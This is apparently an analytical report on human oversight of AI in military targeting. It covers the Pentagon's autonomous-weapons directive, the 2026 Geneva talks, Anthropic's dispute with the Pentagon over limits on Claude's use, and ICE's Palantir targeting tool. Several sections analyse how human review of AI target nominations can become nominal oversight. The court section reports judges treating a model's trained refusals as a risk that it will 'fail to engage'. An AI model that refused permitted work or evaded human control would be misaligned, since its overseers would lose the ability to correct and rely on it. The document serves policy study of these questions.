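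Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They agree that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose defining oversight as activity that makes harm less likely or less severe, and deliberately assigning it to people with the training, time and authority to intervene. They also spread it over several layers, so that a tired reviewer at the first layer would not be the only protection. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI report on one patient, a senior colleague audits past decisions using software that records them, and others watch for a decline in the system's performance and can have it retrained.

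Design can also help at the first layer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explores how the user interface could support oversight without reducing automation. In a scenario from *Who is controlling whom?*, for example, an AI system chooses where to bring down a drone carrying a bomb, and the operator can confirm the site or veto it and pick another from a set of options. These alternatives make a veto more realistic, because the operator can reject the system's choice without letting the drone reach its target.

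These proposals mostly describe designs without showing that they work. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and leave much of the testing to future research. For now, Green has the stronger case about the burden of proof. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review the justification and approve it through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

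Armed forces could not publish every detail of a targeting system for such a review. Before commanders use the system, however, the armed forces could give a legislative committee or an independent inspector the results of tests with planted errors, including how many errors reviewers missed at the pace expected in war.

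## Rules on autonomous weapons in Washington and Geneva

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, has required testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. A government could use it as a model for requiring its armed forces to test human reviewers before fielding targeting software. The directive doesn't cover most targeting software because, like the UN talks in Geneva, it is about weapons.

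### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets once activated is an *autonomous weapon system*, even if a supervisor can stop it. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and guide the missile at the end of its flight, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

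The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use in combat. It excludes mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office in 2023, said other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Most important for decision-support, the directive excludes any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

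Every weapon the directive covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several clauses make this phrase more concrete. The military must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to defeat them. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, a requirement that addresses the kind of mistake that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

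Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the same approvals. So does an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

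There are four exemptions from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming them.

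A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode appears to fall under the second exemption because it targets missiles and aircraft, although the two friendly aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003 both had people aboard. Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard and go through the ordinary weapons-buying process.

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, calls the 2023 version its first major update. The update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and created a working group to help officials through the process. Breaking Defense (2023) judged that the update made a vague procedure usable without adding major new limits.

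Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. The military may have had no weapon that needed review, it may have conducted reviews in secret, or officials may have interpreted the exemptions broadly. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed anything.

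### A drone, a nomination and a click

Suppose software searches video of a large valley, compares several thousand vehicles with images of missile launchers and nominates one vehicle as a target. An operator looks at the nomination and clicks to approve it. An armed drone then flies to the vehicle, recognises it and destroys it.

This drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because the operator selected the target. The size of a change to the procedure does not determine whether it alters that classification.

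| Procedure | Who selects the target under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator studies the nomination for an hour, then clicks | Operator | No |
| The operator clicks after two seconds | Operator | No |
| The drone attacks the nominated vehicle unless the operator objects within ten seconds | Drone | Yes |
| The operator sends the drone to attack any launcher it finds in the valley | Drone | Yes |

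The directive draws the line in the same place as the do-nothing test. The drone waits for a click in the first two procedures but not in the last two. The phrase "specific groups of targets" is ambiguous. An operator who has seen a convoy and orders an attack on it has arguably selected every truck in it, but one who names only a type of vehicle has not.

To "select" a target can mean choosing it from everything in the valley, as the software did, or accepting a single proposed vehicle, as the operator did. The directive counts only the operator's choice as selection, even if the operator never looked at another vehicle and would have approved any vehicle the software nominated.

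This way of drawing the line is practical because officials have to classify a weapon before anyone builds it, when they can tell whether it will wait for an operator's approval but not how long a tired operator will spend on each decision in a future war. The drawback is that the requirement of human judgment is also a requirement about design. A drone that waits for approval allows the operator to study a target for an hour, so it can satisfy the directive even if a commander later demands that each decision be made in two seconds.

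The status of the nominating software depends partly on where it runs. If it is built into the drone's control station, it is arguably part of the weapon, and the clauses on clear controls and on data that staff can audit would apply to it. If it runs at a headquarters and supplies targets to many different weapons, as Maven does, officials can easily treat it as something other than a weapon system. Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, calls this a regulatory gap and, in *The End of the Loop* (2026), argues for one standard for AI across the development, selection and engagement of targets.

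Some rules do apply to software that nominates targets. Commanders who use it must still follow the law of war, and in 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles that require its AI to be traceable and reliable. But fielding or changing the software doesn't require the signatures of three senior officials. Under the directive, an approved autonomous drone would need a new review if engineers substantially altered its recognition algorithm, but staff could lower a nominating program's threshold and double the number of people on its list without any review.

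### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The directive's central phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Many governments and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". They disagree about what that involves, but Blanchard and Bruun describe a broadly shared view that people must be able to reasonably foresee and control a weapon's behaviour and effects.

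"Appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary with the situation. The crew of a ship under attack by a dozen missiles may only have time to decide to switch on its defences, while officers planning to bomb a house have time for far more judgment. A single fixed requirement would either leave the ship undefended or be too lax for the officers. But the department that wants to use a weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate, and critics have no agreed minimum to hold it to. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, though governments that accepted the word would still argue about where it lies.

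The choice between "control" and "judgment" is harder. An operator may think carefully before launching a homing missile that he can't control after launch, or have complete control of a weapon and use it without thinking. In Gaza, the air force's crews had ordinary control over their aircraft and bombs, however little thought officers like B. gave to the names on the list. The strikes would have largely satisfied a rule that required control over *weapons*. In this case the American term, "judgment", describes the problem better, and the weak parts of the American wording are "appropriate" and "designed to allow".

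DiNapoli shows that "meaningful human control" can also cover the software that finds targets, if control extends to the whole process. He argues that the Pentagon should adopt this standard for all its uses of AI in targeting, and that it already applies something like it in a disjointed form. So a government's choice of phrase matters less than whether the phrase applies to the software that finds targets or only to the weapon that hits them.

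He also wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of loops. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on the loop if it means only keeping a distance. He finds the same confusion in plans for uncrewed "wingman" aircraft, which human pilots would direct as a coach calls plays. Some people would say that calling the play puts the pilot in the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it.

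Much of this confusion disappears once the speaker says which step the human is involved in. If a pilot calls a play and the wingman fires without further input, the pilot was in the loop for the mission but not for the shot. DiNapoli shares the worry that the human may be there for show, since the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum quality of involvement.

### What Washington changed in 2026

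In 2026 the military, the president and a Senate committee each took steps to revise the American rules. By early December they had produced more plans than binding rules.

| Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No public replacement for the 2023 version |
| Joint targeting doctrine | Approved in April, not published |
| Presidential order for a new directive | Issued in June; its 90 days ran out in September |
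| Rules on military AI in the defence bill | A Senate committee approved them in June; the final bill was still open in October |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Mission approved by the end of November; no commander yet |

The lack of news about a new directive is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed its deadline. The Pentagon did not publicize its April doctrine, which became known in June because Bloomberg had seen a copy. That doctrine is unclassified, but the latest public edition is from 2018.

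The targeting doctrine's passage about AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" comes from a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter adds that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but contains none. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the AI chapter and new material on civilian harm as the key updates.

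The doctrine does not by itself authorise an autonomous weapon, which would still need senior review unless it were exempt. But doctrine shapes what officers plan for and ask industry to build. A Pentagon official responded to the report by saying that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing the present, so the statement is consistent with the new chapter, which describes a possible future. The statement is also consistent with software that nominates thousands of targets, provided that "select" is used in the directive's sense.

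In a presidential memorandum, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive to reflect the rapid progress of AI, the AP reported. The memorandum, issued while Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing limits on the use of Claude, calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. It left open whether the revised policy should keep the phrase about human judgment. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again.

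Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, as long as people had confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A looser policy might aim for this, with people judging the system before using it and not having to judge each target. Autonomous weapons already work this way, but under Bradley's idea AI would also decide what belongs on the target list.

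The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment and adds some of the detail that the directive lacks. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and keep a central record of failures and near misses. The bill would also write the senior review into law. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

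The record-keeping clause could matter most for decision-support, because the committee's provisions deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Whether they would cover a system like Maven depends on the definitions in the final text. Enforcement is also a weak point, because the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

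The committee urged the military to "maximize uses" of the new technology, so the draft is not hostile to autonomous weapons. The draft's main effect would be to make the rules harder to change. A deputy secretary of defense approved the 2023 directive, and a successor could replace it by signing a new one, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Even then, the Pentagon may stop funding something a statute requires, as the cuts to the civilian-harm programme show.

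On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from costly weapons to cheaper ones. Vincent (2026) obtained a memorandum of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability.

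A president can probably create a new command of this kind without authorisation from Congress, although Vincent writes that authorisation is needed. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cites the statute under which a president can create a command and then notify Congress within 60 days. The special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may still need legislation.

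The command would change who builds autonomous weapons and how fast, but not the definition of one. Nothing in the announced plans exempts its drones from senior review. But if the command produces many new models quickly, the few very senior officials who conduct that review will have many more decisions to make than the process was designed for. They could then have too little time to examine each model properly, the same problem that reviewers of a long target list face.

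### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which has been the main international forum on the subject ever since.

The group has worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that defines an autonomous weapon much as the American directive does. Its standard for human involvement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the wording of both camps and postpones the argument between them. The draft also contains widely agreed practical measures, including a responsible chain of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. Blanchard and Bruun think these measures would be just as relevant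 to decision-support.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding, two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets and the area and time in which they operate. The ban would therefore cover a drone that selected and killed a person by itself, but not a program like Lavender, which only nominated people for officers to approve. The ICRC separately calls for legal review of some decision-support software, but this would not bring the software under the ban.

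In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to review the convention. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarising The Guardian, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 am on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The two accounts are consistent if several powers opposed the proposal and Russia was the last to hold out.

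The conference settled for a two-year mandate for the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

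The ICRC's assessment seems more accurate. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the group was to formulate only elements of an instrument. But the main disagreement, over whether the rules will be binding, is unresolved, and each country that objected in November will still have a veto when the group reports. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty remains possible, but it would require at least one major military power to change its mind.

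States could get around the veto by going through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the ICRC puts the number of supporting states at 163. That is more than the convention's entire membership, so at least 35 of them are not parties to it. A treaty negotiated outside the convention could be stricter. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it and might well not join this one.

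The General Assembly has also begun separate work on military AI in general. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution and invited views from governments and others. This work extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves, so it could cover software like Lavender or Maven. The REAIM summits, an international series on responsible military AI, are similarly broad. Neither had produced binding rules on decision-support when Blanchard and Bruun wrote in 2025, and no international forum was devoted to it.

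### Where decision-support could fit

Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways states could deal with decision-support in targeting. They think the facts could justify any of the three and that the choice will depend on political will.

One option is to add decision-support to the talks on autonomous weapons. The strongest argument for this is that delegates in Geneva have spent a decade on how people supervise machines, how automation affects the laws of war and who answers for mistakes, all of which applies to a person approving target nominations. Using the existing forum would also be cheaper and quicker than creating another. However, the expert group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons, and the group has deliberately avoided tying its work to any particular technology. The case for regulating decision-support rests largely on problems with AI and data, and the group might overlook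 the relevant experience of health services and police forces. The subject is also so broad that delegates would either deal only with the software closest to a weapon or spread their attention over everything from target lists to supply planning.

States could discuss AI decision-support in a separate forum, which could look at matters that the weapons talks have neglected, such as the mass surveillance that supplies data to a system like Lavender and its effect on human rights. The forum could be part of the General Assembly's work or the REAIM summits, or a working group under the experts in Geneva. It would take time, money and expertise, since delegates would have to start by agreeing on what counts as decision-support. Two forums might also produce conflicting rules for the same machine. For example, a Patriot battery could fall under one set of rules in semi-automatic mode and another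 in automatic mode.

States could take no specific approach to decision-support and leave it to general principles on military AI. This would be flexible and would avoid rules that soon go out of date because they were written around one type of product. It would likely produce broad statements that people should remain responsible for the use of force. Israel and the United States already say this about their own systems, so such statements would probably change very little. It would also be hard to derive detailed measures from them, such as how recent the evidence for a target must be.

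The outcome of the November conference weakens the case for the first option, at least until 2028. The expert group has two years to produce a text that every party will accept, and adding software that armies already use every day would give reluctant governments another reason to reject it. A separate process in the General Assembly would avoid that problem, but it would probably begin with voluntary standards, which the armed forces that use the most targeting software could ignore.

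Within its present mandate, the Geneva group can decide what "select" means. If its text treated a weapon as autonomous whenever the person approving its targets had no real opportunity to reject them, the text would cover what Blanchard and Bruun call de facto autonomous weapons. Inspectors would have trouble applying this definition, because the same drone could change from semi-autonomous to autonomous when that person got busy. Governments that want a stable classification for buying weapons would have good reason to resist it.

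National rules could cover targeting software more directly. The Pentagon already has a procedure, officials and a flowchart for approving autonomous weapons. It could keep its definition of an autonomous weapon and also require senior approval before anyone fields a program that nominates people or buildings for attack, or substantially changes the program's threshold for nominating them.

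## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Anthropic's contract terms barred the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides' 2026 dispute over these limits raises the question of whether an AI supplier may decide how much autonomy a weapon has.

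### From contract talks to a ban

The fullest public chronology is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two limits applied throughout. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, so in early 2026 it was defending existing terms.

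On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

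Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the other treated Claude as essential to it.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

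### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
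| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. It had backed away from this claim by the time of the ruling, because the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

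The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which the majority considered a way to "manipulate" the product under Section 4713. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its motive irrelevant. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges worried a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

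These findings about the technology are compatible. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that an installed model doesn't change. But training happens before delivery, so a model could arrive with a refusal built in, and nobody would need a remote switch. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which would probably reveal obvious refusals but not every rare one.

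The courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin noted that the limits had been in place for two years without causing concern, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. That reasoning is persuasive for Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, since a contractor's unrelated use of Claude can't make a weapon fail. The contract dispute alone could more easily explain the narrower exclusion from military systems.

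Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that Congress passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not aim it at an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. If a built-in restriction counts as manipulation, another contractor could risk the same designation by designing targeting software to wait for human approval and refusing to remove that feature.

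On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

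### Is the machine unreliable, or is it wrong to let it decide?

There are two reasons to forbid a model to fire by itself. One is that today's models make too many mistakes, and a ban based on this reason should be relaxed as models become more reliable. The other is the moral view that a human ought to make the decision however good the model is, so better models would not justify relaxing the ban.

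Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" today to power such weapons. He also wrote that the weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. That offer suggests Anthropic did not think it always wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. Amodei added that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet, a requirement that could also be met.

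His main argument about surveillance was moral. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values, even when it is legal. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more capable model would make this worse. Anthropic also had a practical worry that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

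Some of Anthropic's statements cover both limits. Amodei wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request, and the company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The court referred to the company's "practical and moral reasons".

I don't think this language commits Anthropic to the view that only a human may decide to kill. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. That is a moral duty, but what it requires depends on how well the product works, just as a carmaker may refuse on moral grounds to sell a car with faulty brakes and then sell it once the brakes work.

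An essay that Amodei published in January fits this reading less well. It discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons, and called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If the worry is that a government could turn such weapons on its own people, making them more reliable would increase the danger. Having a human approve every shot would not remove the danger if that human served a dictator, because the worry is about who commands the weapons.

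In his February statement, Amodei also did not specify what error rate would meet Anthropic's reliability objection or who should measure it. Suppose soldiers misidentify two targets in 100 and a future model misidentifies one. Anthropic might agree that the model was ready, or it might object that thousands of copies would fail together because they shared the same fault. Without a standard, the Pentagon could not know what would satisfy the company.

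### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to all AI suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. In a memo to staff obtained by the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's reported arrangement as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei was a competitor writing in anger.

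Any laboratory's contract limits the Pentagon more firmly if it contains its own prohibition than if it only repeats existing law and policy. If a clause forbids autonomous weapons only where Pentagon policy does, the Pentagon can loosen the clause by changing its policy. Similarly, a technical safety layer is a reliable limit only if the supplier has a firm right to keep it in place.

More than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on military use of the company's Gemini models, Fortune (2026) reported, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

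Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the limits Anthropic sought would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do at the time. The Pentagon objected to having a supplier impose them.

### Does the red line protect the wrong thing?

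Rosa Villar, who researches international law at the University of Aberdeen, thinks Anthropic's limit on weapons may be valuable but misses much of the danger. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar objects that the limit makes the mere presence of a human who authorises an attack look like the central safeguard. Decision-support software can undermine human judgment as much as an autonomous weapon can. It determines which features of a person matter, combines them into a target profile and presents the result as ready for attack. The person who approves it may know too little about the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. Villar thinks armed forces then use the approval to make a controversial technology look legitimate.

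Anthropic's two limits would have permitted most of what has gone wrong in the targeting cases so far. A program like Lavender only nominates people, so a limit on autonomous weapons would not cover it. It also relied on surveillance of Palestinians, whom a limit on surveillance of Americans does not protect. Claude reportedly flagged potential targets in the Iran war, which the limits also allowed. In his March statement, Amodei said he was proud of Anthropic's support for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

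Villar's objection also complicates the argument from reliability. If a model is too unreliable to fire at a target, it is probably too unreliable to choose one, unless the person reviewing its choice catches its mistakes. Anthropic's line therefore depends on the quality of human review, but neither of its two limits sets a standard for that review.

Villar goes too far, though, when she argues that a target profile prevents its user from understanding the context. An analyst with the time, access and orders to open the sources behind a profile can still do so. Villar accepts that software which only displays information is compatible with real judgment, and a nomination that comes with its evidence is not so different from that software.

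The best reply on Anthropic's behalf is that a supplier should set limits it can define and check. A requirement that a weapon wait for a person's decision is easier to define and check than a standard for how carefully an analyst reviews a name. To police the quality of review, Anthropic would need to follow individual operations, which Amodei said was not a private company's role. Emil Michael had already accused Anthropic of seeking an "approval role", saying its leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

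This reply works better for defining the limit than for checking whether it is followed. The California court found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or how it uses Claude, so the company couldn't verify even a simple ban on autonomous firing. An inspector with access to the weapon could verify such a ban, and doing so would be much easier than assessing thousands of approvals.

It is not entirely clear which weapons count as fully autonomous. Amodei described them as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and he supported partially autonomous weapons. A drone that attacks unless an operator objects is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but might not be fully autonomous under Amodei's description.

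A supplier could also ask for easily defined safeguards in decision-support, such as a log of which sources each reviewer opened or regular tests with planted errors. Anthropic would still have to rely on someone else to check that these were in place, but that is equally true of the limit it chose.

### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI within the law. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can restrict what those forces do, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses it disliked, the rules of war would vary with the product each unit had, and an enemy might benefit from a refusal that commanders did not expect. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty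 a critical supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a serious argument, and it would apply equally to a company whose values its critics found repugnant. However, the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal to sell was not a veto. Amodei and Lin both accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The democratic argument supports replacing Anthropic, but it doesn't justify making a contractor with no military use for Claude stop dealing with the company.

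As Lyngaas notes, the law sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in finding and striking targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore leaves the decision largely to the department that wants to use the weapon, unless Congress legislates.

The reason for a limit affects who is entitled to set it. Anthropic knows things about how Claude fails that the Pentagon may not, and Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from that knowledge. Such knowledge gives a supplier good grounds to say that its product isn't fit for a purpose. Anthropic has no comparable expertise on whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill. It may follow its conscience about what to sell, but it has no special claim to decide that question for everyone else.

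A company's refusal is more like a veto when the customer has no other supplier. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove them. Anthropic had leverage during that time, although Amodei promised to keep supplying the military for as long as the transition took. When several suppliers are available, Anthropic's limits can keep Claude out of an autonomous weapon but can't stop the Pentagon from building one with another company's model.

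## Choosing whom to arrest and deport: ICE's software

Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, also supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since June 2025, deportation officers have used one of its tools, Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), to find people they may arrest. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, says that ELITE helps with addresses and that officers make the decisions. Officers who testified about a raid in Oregon said they also used it to choose where to go.

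### A map, a dossier and a score

Much of the public detail comes from *ELITE*, a January 2026 report by 404 Media that drew on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony. 404 Media later published a version of the user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

ELITE shows potential deportation targets as pins on a map. Selecting a person opens a dossier containing their name, date of birth, photograph and Alien Registration Number, an identifier the government assigns to immigrants. It also has a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for the person's address. Some of the data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles citizenship applications, according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. Another source is CLEAR, which may be a commercial investigation product from Thomson Reuters.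 Language models extract further addresses from criminal records and warrants.

Officers can filter the map by personal details, criminal history, location or operation. One filter shows groups of people whom ICE's leadership has singled out for action. Officers can also draw a shape around an area and select many of the people inside it at once.

The confidence score estimates whether someone lives at an address, not whether ICE may deport that person. Officers in the Oregon case testified that the pins marked people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports from the judge's opinion that the term could even apply to someone who immigrated lawfully and later became a citizen. A citizen could therefore have a score of 95. The score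 also can't show who is at home at six in the morning, because it rests on address records.

ICE also pays Palantir for ImmigrationOS, a larger platform that combines criminal and immigration files. Jacobs, in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*, says it ranks leads for field officers and sets priorities for removal, from violent offenders to people who overstayed a visa. In *From Records to Raids*, a legal analysis, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) could not determine from public records whether ELITE is part of that purchase or a separate one. 404 Media reported in *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* that a senior ICE official told a border security conference in May 2026 that Palantir's systems effectively gave officials a list of 20 million people on their iPhones.

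### Why officers go where the pins are dense

If a house has one pin and the person has about a 10% chance of living there, "you're not going to go there", said an officer from ICE's Fugitive Operations Unit, identified in the court papers as JB. Officers using the map look for a denser group of pins.

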